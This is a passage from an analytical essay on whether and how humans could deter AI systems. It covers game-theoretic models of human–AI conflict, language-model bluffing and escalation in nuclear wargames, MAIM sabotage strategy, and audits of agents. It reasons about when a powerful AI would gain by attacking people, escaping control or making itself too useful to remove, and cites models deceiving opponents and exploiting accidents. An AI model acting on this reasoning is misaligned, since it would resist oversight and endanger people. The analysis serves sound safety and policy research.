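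Salib and Goldstein reply that the rights should come with duties. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and require them to report how they use their computing power. An AI that broke these rules would pay a penalty based on how much the breach had helped it escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement. Giving AIs property rights would help with condition 2, because courts would then have something to take away from them.

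These duties are sensible, but they need someone strong enough to enforce them. An AI that secretly crossed the line might become too powerful to fine. The duties could slow the shift in power while people were still ahead, but would do little once people had fallen behind.

Salib and Goldstein's more basic reply is that a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so rights could at worst delay the conflict. They admit that the later conflict could be worse. In the two-period example, the delay would cut people's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.1. Their claim that conflict is almost certain also depends on the payoffs they chose. They acknowledge that other games might fit, including some in which neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent.

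Suppose the payoffs change because the AI needs people to run power stations and repair its computers, so that a successful attack is worth 2,500 to it instead of 5,000. It would then rather leave peaceful people alone and get 3,000. But people would still get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, so they would attack, and the AI would expect it. For peace to last, each side has to depend on the other. If people also relied on the AI so much that attacking it was worth only 2,500 to them, peace could last, provided that each side was more than two-thirds sure that the other would stay peaceful.

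With these payoffs, the case for rights is weaker, because peace is possible without them. But that peace would be temporary, because once robots could do the repairs, a successful attack might again be worth 5,000 to the AI. People's dependence on the AI would make them more reluctant to act.

Instead of attacking or waiting passively in the meantime, an AI could make itself so useful that people could not remove it without serious harm to themselves. A war would then do more damage, so people would be less likely to launch a preventive attack. But their threats would also be harder to believe, as in the case of the hospital.

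### An AI that needs nothing and fears nothing

Goldstein deliberately leaves AIs far stronger than people out of his analysis. He compares such a conflict to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses so little by fighting that there is nothing to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein likewise say that giving such an AI rights would make no difference, because humans would die either way.

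The bargaining model suggests that the largest share people can hold by force alone is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), where p is now their own chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of resources the war would destroy. If both are 1%, people can hold almost 2%. Their share falls to zero only if both p and d do.

How bad a tiny share would be depends on how much there is to divide. In Nelson's simulation proposal, a hostile AI with the whole world at its disposal gave up only a thousandth of its gains by sparing people. If that proportion is right, an AI would do better to spare people when it thought an attack carried slightly more than a 0.1% risk of losing, or expected one to destroy slightly more than 0.1% of its resources. Extreme power therefore lowers an AI's expected losses from an attack, but it may also make people's share less worth taking.

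The grim conclusion follows only if several things are true together. The AI must be practically certain to win while losing almost nothing. It must also be able to keep its computers running without people, have no use for people that would justify the resources needed to support them, and have something to gain by removing them. People who doubt the conclusion usually challenge one of these conditions.

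One reply is that AIs depend on human industry. Chips, electricity and cooling equipment come from long supply chains, and an AI that killed the workers who run them might not survive. This is a strong reason for an early AI to hold back, but it becomes a poor one once an AI has capable robots. The dependence also protects people less than it seems to, because an AI that still needed workers could pay or force a small number of them to keep the machines running.

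Others stress that the AI could not be sure of winning. A small doubt about victory restrains an AI that would have nearly everything without a war, but hardly restrains one that people still tightly control. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 99% chance of victory. If peace gives it 97% of the resources, it will keep the peace as long as war would destroy more than about 2% of them. If peace gives it only half, war would have to destroy almost half of everything to deter it.

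People could also deliberately make a war more damaging to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips, which would probably hurt an AI more than it would hurt people. An off switch that worked only some of the time could help too. Both ideas are forms of second strike, and they have the usual problems of credibility and false alarms. They would also matter less to an AI that had already stored enough chips or could build its own factories.

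One reply comes from the economic principle of comparative advantage. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but she hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An AI that was better than people at everything might likewise hire them for its less valuable tasks, because its computing time would be worth more elsewhere.

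This works only if people don't use up what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it can hire people to maintain its computers and pay them in vaccine designs, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it would do better to take the power stations and leave them without electricity. They think a more powerful AI might solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion, and run short of chips instead. That is possible, but the AI could still take people's electricity in the years before the fusion plants are built.

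The argument also has a gap. Comparative advantage shows that Alice gains more by hiring Betty than by having nothing to do with her, but not that she gains more by hiring Betty than by taking Betty's house. Trade would protect people only if their work was worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the land, energy and materials they use. The wage it was willing to pay might also be too low for a person to live on.

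A very powerful AI might also be as indifferent to people as people are to most insects. Its projects could still harm people, just as builders destroy insects' nests without having anything against insects. People would be safe only if those projects happened to leave them enough room.

Most of these protections weaken as AI improves. Robots would make it less dependent on human workers, experience would make it less doubtful of winning, and better machines would make human labour less valuable. The AI's goals are an exception, because greater power does not by itself give it a reason to remove people. If it would gain nothing by removing them, B is zero or less, and peace does not depend on anyone's ability to punish it.

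## How language models handle threat and escalation compared with people

Deterrence theory and the bargaining model both describe players who look ahead, predict the other side and compare gains with losses. People do this imperfectly. Experiments can now help show whether language models do it at all. Researchers have had them lead countries in simulated crises, advise governments, and play games that people had already played in laboratories.

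In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of those models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices. Such comparisons with experts are scarce. Two larger studies from 2026 include nuclear weapons but have no human players.

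### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

One player led State Alpha, which had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which had a much larger army. On each turn a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a signal and an action. The signal was a declared intention, which the action did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both players moved at the same time.

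Payne could measure bluffing because the models' signals were separate from their actions. At the lower levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the range from a nuclear test to a limited nuclear strike, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and its opponents rated its recent signals "not credible" in 21% of their assessments, compared with 8% for Claude.

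The models judged credibility much as people do, by comparing what an opponent had said with what it had done, but they could be badly wrong. GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and in one game Gemini concluded that "Alpha is bluffing" shortly before GPT-5.2, playing Alpha, chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices (6.9%). Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, and suggests that training may have made capitulation hard to learn, or that the models saw any concession as ruinous to their reputations.

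The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side won outright once it was five points ahead. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the kind of deal that the bargaining model describes was not possible. The models did not see the numbers behind each action, but they saw the results of each turn. Some of their instructions also warned that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack.

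Kennedy and Khrushchev each made concessions during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, and both benefited. Payne's scoring did not allow both sides to gain by conceding, so the models' lack of concessions is weak evidence that they cannot compromise.

### Did the threats deter anyone?

Payne counted 28 turns on which a model chose a limited nuclear strike or a higher level of escalation and the game continued. Opponents de-escalated after only 4 of them, or 14% (another passage in the paper gives 18%). Payne presents this as a failure of deterrence, but deterrence had already failed when somebody first used a nuclear weapon. The figure measures whether nuclear use made an opponent back down from a fight already under way, which is compellence, as Payne also recognises. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that human governments are not good at nuclear compellence either.

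The 28 turns leave out any strike that ended the game, because there was no next turn in which to observe a response. Fearon found the same kind of selection effect in the historical datasets. The 28 turns also include some threats against cities, which rank above limited strikes on Payne's ladder even though they involve no launch.

A similar problem affects the 285 conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Payne counted a threat as effective if the opponent de-escalated on the next turn, which happened 27% of the time. But if GPT-5.2 warned an opponent not to use nuclear weapons, and the opponent kept fighting without them, the threat may have worked even though Payne would count it as a failure.

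First use is a better test. By Payne's count, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, although both sides had nuclear weapons and usually threatened to use them. The players had unusually little to lose, so this is not clear evidence that deterrence failed. Nuclear combat wore down both armies, but a player could attack the enemy's cities and still win. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both players chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Threats against cities also gained their full value in territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to go first. In the deterrence formula, B was therefore large and L was small.

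Deterrence was harder still because each player saw the other's signal only after both had moved, so a warning about the current turn always came too late. A cleaner experiment would run the same crisis with and without the defender's ability to retaliate, deliver the warning before the attacker moves, and compare how often the attacker went ahead despite the warning.

Payne also concludes that conflict speeds up when both sides are highly credible. In the supporting game, two copies of Claude that believed each other's threats used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played all 40 turns without going beyond talk of nuclear weapons. Two copies of Gemini, which trusted each other least, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. Each pair played only one game, so these results are better evidence about the three models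 than about the effect of credibility.

### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In the open-ended games, its most escalatory action was typically to move nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. Payne's explanation is that training gave GPT-5.2 a strong but conditional preference for restraint, which no longer held when defeat was certain.

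Ordinary calculation could produce some of the same behaviour. Nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so a player expects no punishment and gains nothing from a reputation for restraint. The trading partners that Salib and Goldstein describe face the same problem when they know which exchange will be their last. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote on the final turn that "there is no future turn to recover", then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

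That explanation covers only some of the games. Half of those with a deadline ended more than two turns before it, and one of GPT-5.2's most extreme escalations came on turn 5 of a possible 15. Scenarios with deadlines also tended to be more frightening. Players in one were told that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", and players in another that "all options must be considered". Payne admits that the deadline's effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. The best evidence for a separate effect is a remark that GPT-5.2 still held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when nothing enforced the deadline.

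If the effect is real, it matters outside wargames, because a developer who tells an agent when it will be retired is also telling it when its last turn will be.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, including announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5, 10 or 15% chance that the computer would replace the action with another up to three steps higher. The chance depended on how likely the model had rated a miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. At 10% a turn, a player who spends ten turns at the nuclear level has a 65% chance of at least one accident.

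This rule affects how the three all-out nuclear attacks should be interpreted. GPT-5.2 launched two by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of smaller strikes in the other. Gemini launched the third on purpose, and Claude never launched one.

After an accident, a model could have told its opponent that it had not meant to escalate. The instructions suggested that the models consider this, but none tried it. Some treated the confusion as useful, and Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was. In the cases Payne quotes, the opponents took the accident as a sign of bad character. An honest explanation might not have helped much, since an aggressor could give the same one. Still, condition 5 depends on this kind of assurance.

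Recognising the danger did not always lead to restraint. Playing against itself, Claude wrote that it was in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and on the same turn chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) reports that in a small number of trials with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which Mazarr calls anecdotal, models that knew about the risks of escalation were still drawn into contests that spiralled towards conflict. People do this too, as the German chancellor did in July 1914.

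### Models as advisers

Jensen and colleagues instead tested what models recommend when a government asks for advice. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest concerned arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and whether to stop another country from building them. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences that raised the pressure. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

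In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening force, or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. They chose a nuclear option between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of the time. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear force less than 2% of the time.

That is far below the 95% of games in Payne's study, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the gap exists because Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, gave players more chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each of two players had a 2% chance of using one on each turn, at least one of them would do so in about 47% of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the alarming scenarios, and opponents who kept escalating. Calling a model a hawk or a dove based on either study alone is therefore risky.

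The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This would complicate deterring an AI, because a threat that works on four instances of a model might fail on the fifth. A model can be consistent without being cautious, as Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

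The country a model was advising affected its choices more than added pressure did. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose nuclear options an average of 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding text about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike never changed a model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points.

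These differences may be reasonable. Pakistan's policy is to threaten early nuclear use against a conventional attack, and in a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The differences also show how much a model's answers depend on its training data about a country, beyond the facts in the scenario.

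Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether 8% or 23% is high by human standards. Experts might disagree with each other as much as the models did.

In a small check relevant to the missing concessions in Payne's study, the researchers repeated some prompts with an extra option that let the model propose its own course of action. On arms control, models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Payne's models could choose among many degrees of retreat, but no available action paired a concession with one from the other side.

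### Simple games that people have also played

Language models and people have played simple games under nearly the same rules, so their behavior can be compared much more directly. These games also isolate abilities that deterrence depends on, such as predicting an opponent, caring about later rounds, and responding to punishment.

A player can win consistently at repeated rock-paper-scissors only by working out the opponent's pattern. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people in 300-round games against computer opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 found the simpler patterns sooner than people and won more often. A smaller model, GPT OSS 120B, did worse than people, and its results declined as the games went on.

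The researchers then searched for short computer programs that could predict each player's choices. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent made each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which move tended to follow which. These programs are only hypotheses about how the players think, but they fit the results, because a player who notices sequences can exploit more kinds of opponent.

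An AI with this ability could soon learn which threats people carry out and which they don't. But the computer opponents in this experiment never changed their rules. In Payne's games, rivals learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 and then did worse because they relied on it.

Older models adapted less well. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 at rock-paper-scissors against two programs that followed simple patterns. People beat both programs on average, while the models beat one and lost to the other.

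Zheng and colleagues also used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test how much the prospect of future rounds affects players' choices. Players knew the chance that the game would continue after each round. When another round is likely, a player who defects can expect the other to retaliate, so cooperation should rise.

| Chance of another round | People who cooperated | Models that cooperated |
|---|---|---|
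| 0% | 9% | 33% |
| 50% | 27% | 38% |
| 75% | 38% | 38% |

People responded strongly to the chance of future play, but the models hardly responded at all. The models' average also combines two extremes. Whatever the chance of future play, Claude 3.5 cooperated at least 98% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 less than 2% of the time, so neither behaved like a player deterred by the prospect of retaliation.

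In a public goods game, each player decides how many tokens to put into a shared pot, which then grows and is split equally. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player does best by giving nothing. Some versions test punishment directly by letting players pay to punish each other.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a 2006 experiment with people. A player could spend one token either to take three from someone else or to give them one. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, with 0 to 0.88 punishments per reward. Favouring rewards did not prevent cooperation. Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, slightly more than people did. The models trained for step-by-step reasoning contributed much less, and o1-mini contributed only 5.4.

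Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are unsure whether the models understand deterrence or just prefer positive interactions. Llama and the other conventional models almost never gave five tokens or fewer, so they may have favored rewards because they had few obvious offenders to punish. This preference could still use up a lot of resources, because someone has to fund a reward every time a player cooperates, whereas a threat uses few resources as long as it works.

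*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) examines whether punishment raises contributions. In experiments with people, allowing punishment raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. In all six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model tested, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

Under the deterrence formula, one possible reason is that players who gave more received more punishment at three of the six sizes. Complying then brought a larger expected penalty than free-riding, so even a perfectly rational player would have had no reason to give more. The largest model's result is harder to explain, because it aimed its punishment at players who gave little and contributions still did not rise. However, the software recorded unreadable punishment decisions as zero, so some penalties may never have taken effect. Qwen 2.5 is also an old and fairly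 small model, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

### Strategic logic or familiar words?

The language models in Payne's study wrote about credibility, reputation and escalation in terms similar to Schelling's. They may be following the same logic that leads people to these ideas, or they may be repeating what people have written about them. A model that follows the logic should respond to the game's rewards and penalties however the game is described, while one that repeats texts should respond to the description.

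There is good evidence that the way a situation is described affects how language models respond to it. A Prisoner's Dilemma with no chance of a second round is the same game as one that lasts exactly one round, and people cooperated at nearly the same rate in both, 9% and 10%. The models in Zheng and colleagues' study cooperated 33% of the time when the instructions gave a zero chance of continuing and 16% when they set one round. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 100% and 38%. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

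Payne's transcripts contain further signs that the models repeated the descriptions they were given. The leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Beta's leader is described as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, playing Beta, used the same phrase for its own style, which it called a deliberate tool. Payne takes such remarks as evidence of Gemini's own strategy of unpredictability, but Claude also wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played Beta.

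Payne argues that the models were not just imitating the Cold War. Each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and the three styles were very different. In Payne's view, if Cold War history had dictated their choices, all three should have managed the crisis carefully and stopped short of nuclear use. The differences do show that the shared instructions don't fully explain the models' choices. But the models could still have been imitating Cold War writing, since different training could lead them to draw on different texts and, as Payne notes elsewhere, Cold War strategists wrote a great deal about the possible use of small nuclear weapons.

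The strongest evidence for real calculation comes from rock-paper-scissors. Gemini could not have learned from any text which pattern a particular opponent would follow, so it had to infer the pattern from play. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the numbers and storyline of their game for two models, the main patterns of cooperation persisted. In Teo's experiment, calling the same penalty a "punishment", a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect, which suggests that the models were not reacting mainly to the associations of words.

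Teo proposes an intermediate account, in which a model identifies the kind of game it is in, retrieves a suitable strategy and keeps to it. The largest Qwen model gave more when the game had no fixed end, as theory recommends. But when the instructions announced the final round, it almost always gave its usual amount, whereas people tend to give less. Teo adds that more capable models do defect in the last round. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is consistent with this, so newer models may calculate more and retrieve less.

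A fairly simple experiment could help show whether a model responds to the scoring of a crisis game or to its wording. Researchers could keep the wording of a nuclear crisis but change the scoring so that compromise wins, then restore the scoring and redescribe the crisis as a dispute over delivery slots at a warehouse. A model that responds to the scoring would change its play only in the first test, while one that responds to the wording would change only in the second.

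For now, it seems most likely that the better models can calculate when a game is simple and gives quick feedback, but rely more on familiar stories when a situation is detailed and feedback is poor. This matters for deterrence because a serious threat by people against an AI would involve many details and would probably happen only once. A model would also have little history to draw on, and much of what people have written about such threats is fiction.

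### What role-play can show

All the losses in these wargames fell on the characters the models played. If State Alpha lost its cities, the model playing its president lost nothing outside the game. The wargames therefore can't test condition 2, whether the AI itself has something to lose. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly warn that the behaviour in their own game came from prompted simulations and is not evidence of "autonomous intent".

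Role-play is much better evidence of a model's abilities than of its aims, because a model must have a skill to use it in a role. Claude's habit of building trust at low stakes and then going further than it had signaled at high stakes would be just as useful to an AI with its own aims. So would the ability to predict opponents and recognize empty threats. By this standard, the models Payne tested could already understand a threat and reason about whether to believe it, which supports condition 3 and part of condition 4.

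Bad behaviour also matters when the model is only playing a part. Companies often assign roles to their agents, and an agent that treats its work as a story can still send real emails and delete real files.

A model's behavior in a role is poor evidence of what it would want outside one. It may destroy imaginary cities, or behave well as a fictional president, only because the role calls for it. Traits that persist across roles are more informative. Claude never ordered an all-out nuclear attack, whichever leader it played. GPT-5.2 kept trying to spare civilians even while ordering nuclear strikes. These habits did not come from either leader's description, so they probably reflect training. But the evidence comes from only 14 games per model, and the habits may only reflect how the models tell stories.

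Another way to tell whether a model is playing a role or pursuing its own aims is to have someone outside the game tell it, halfway through a crisis, to stop playing and do something else. None of these studies tried this. A model that was only playing a role should drop the conflict at once, so nobody would need to deter it, whereas an AI pursuing its own aims would have a reason to continue.

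## Three cases judged by the same test

The six conditions for deterrence can be used to compare three cases that people often discuss as if they were one: states that threaten each other's AI projects, a company that tells its language-model agent about a possible audit, and people facing a single AI, which nobody has built yet, that is much stronger than any state.

### States that threaten each other's AI projects

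In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, as a counterpart to Cold War mutual assured destruction. A country with sole control of a superintelligence might dominate all the others, and a country that lost control of one might destroy them along with itself. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage such a project before it is complete, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin one.

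A rival might begin its sabotage by secretly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To limit this escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss what would provoke them, accept inspections, and build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

Both sides here are governments, so condition 1 holds about as well as it did in the Cold War. Both also have a great deal to lose, but sabotage might not destroy enough of it to deter them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a government that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed.

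An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a government would gain 100 if its project succeeded and lose the 10 it had spent if the project were sabotaged. If q is the chance that sabotage succeeds, going ahead is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q, and never starting is worth 0, so going ahead is better unless q is above about 91%.

MIRI doubts that sabotage can be that reliable. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and a developer who finds tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

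A threat to a wider range of targets would be more powerful. If the government also stood to lose ports and power stations, bringing its total loss to 300, a chance of slightly over 25% would be enough to deter it. But this would be deterrence by punishment, and carrying out the threat would be much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. Threats against the riskiest research would push that government towards safer research. Protecting the project would use up money and effort, and a government that fortified its data centres while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This seems plausible, but it gives more reason to think that threats would slow a race than that they would prevent one. Fortification could also make matters worse. *Against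 racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

### What a rival can see

To carry out its threat in time, a government has to know how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is harder than it looks. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leaves no physical trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less money and equipment than its American rivals. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, and in many laboratories at once. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because agents who monitor a project can also steal its secrets.

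Poor visibility leads to two kinds of mistake. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or it might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service. In the deterrence formula, the first mistake lowers q and the second raises r.

Suppose an intelligence agency flags 90% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones, and the government successfully sabotages every project flagged. Then q − r is 0.7. If the agency, afraid of missing dangerous projects, starts flagging 95% of them but also 60% of harmless ones, q − r falls to 0.35. The threat is then half as strong, even though the agency misses fewer dangerous projects. Even at the original rates, if one large project in twenty were dangerous, the government would sabotage about four harmless projects for every dangerous one.

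Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would help. They are right that the danger would exist without their proposal, but the objection also concerns whether the threat would work, and r is just as high whatever its cause. MIRI adds that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to secure the inspections, but a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

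Governments also have to know which act would trigger an attack. The main red line in MAIM is what its proponents call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and build their own successors. MIRI objects that automation increases smoothly, so a government can keep adding a little more without any one step seeming to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model considerably more capable after its main training. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the early stages of this process may already have begun, because AI engineering now depends so heavily on coding agents.

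Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. If talks fail, small acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

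The cyberattack example only partly supports their case. Everyone notices when a power grid goes down, so the uncertainty is about how the victim would respond. With automated research, a rival might not know that anything had happened, which makes a vague line much harder to enforce.

Governments may also be unwilling to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, particularly while many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear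 weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax. On this evidence, a threat of secret sabotage is fairly credible, but a threat of missile strikes is not.

### A threat with no second strike

Mutual assured destruction depended on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on attacking before a rival builds superintelligence. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which was that neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption. They describe the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid and compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Preemption can deter without a second strike if the rival expects it to succeed. But the attack has to come before the rival has superintelligence,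 because after that the rival may be able to block it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the contrast with a small model. A nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V, or fails and brings damage D. Leaving out the fixed cost of trying, it breaks even when

V = (1 − π)D / π

If D is 1,000 and the strike has a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, it is worth attempting for any prize above 1,000. If better-protected weapons cut that chance to 10%, the prize has to exceed 9,000. A secure second strike therefore makes waiting attractive. Waiting offers no such safety in the model's AI race, because the follower ends up with almost nothing if the leader keeps control of its AI and suffers the same catastrophe as the leader if the leader loses control.

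This result depends on the winner dominating everyone completely. Wildeford, among others, questioned that assumption in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the United States and China may be only months apart, but reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If so, the losing side would keep an ordinary second-strike capability and have less reason to panic.

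### Riding it out

RAND has published an alternative that tries to restore the missing second strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to prepare for a rival's use of AI instead of trying to prevent its development. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the best people. Under the strategy, the United States would develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons and make its AI industry harder to disrupt. The strategy is inspired by the changes that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, and it aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it.

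MAIM and Rideout differ on whether data centres should be protected. MAIM works only while they are vulnerable, so it discourages governments from fortifying them, whereas Rideout would make them more resilient. The two also try to deter different acts. MAIM is a threat against building superintelligence, while Rideout aims to discourage military aggression during the transition to AGI, whoever builds it.

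Mazarr proposes a similar plan, which includes a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. That would help with condition 5, where MAIM is weakest. A country that could absorb an attack would also have less reason to strike first, just as a Cold War leader with sheltered missiles was less anxious about a doubtful alarm.

These plans are weak in that they rely heavily on having time to adapt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, in some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. If progress were sudden, a well-protected power grid might not help much. Rideout also does nothing directly to stop a country from losing control of its own AI, which Rendall and colleagues count as a separate danger of racing, along with war and being overtaken. MAIM does try to stop projects that risk this,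 though its threats may be unreliable. On balance, resilience looks like the safer policy for two governments that distrust each other, but they would also need some other way to limit the most dangerous research.

### An agent that reads about an audit

A company dealing with today's agents can meet condition 6 much more easily. It can end a session or retrain the model with little harm to itself, provided the agent stays within its reach. The agent can also understand the warning, as long as the company shows it to each new instance.

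It is much less clear whether the agent has anything to lose. Misbehaviour fell as the stated chance of an audit rose, but the agent may have taken the warning as a hint about what the company wanted. None of the experiments isolated the effect of assurance either, so we don't know whether condition 2 or condition 5 is met.

The company should still mention the audits, because doing so takes almost no effort and sometimes helps. It should also carry them out, because an audit can find misbehaviour that the warning didn't prevent, and the company can then fix the problem by other means.

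### An AI stronger than any state

An AI would probably have to go through a period when people could still stop it. Rendall and colleagues think this would be people's only chance against a superintelligence determined to resist them. That brings back the danger that either side might strike first out of fear of the other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a version of this standoff in which peace can last only if the AI prefers it even when people trust it completely. A threat can help create that preference only while people have the power to carry it out.

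Once the AI is much stronger than every state, condition 6 fails by definition. Condition 4 also fails, because an AI that understood its own strength would not expect a punishment that people couldn't impose.

Condition 5 then holds, but only because the AI has little to fear whether or not it complies. Both q and r are close to zero, so any threat has almost no deterrent effect. The bargaining model suggests that a tiny risk might still deter an AI that would gain almost nothing by harming people, but that restraint would come mostly from the AI's goals.

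The table gives a mark for each condition in each case.

| Condition | Rival states | Agent told of a possible audit | AI stronger than any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It decides as one actor | Met: governments decide, about as well as in the Cold War | Partly met: copies share habits but act on what each has seen | Unknown: its copies might cooperate far better than today's do |
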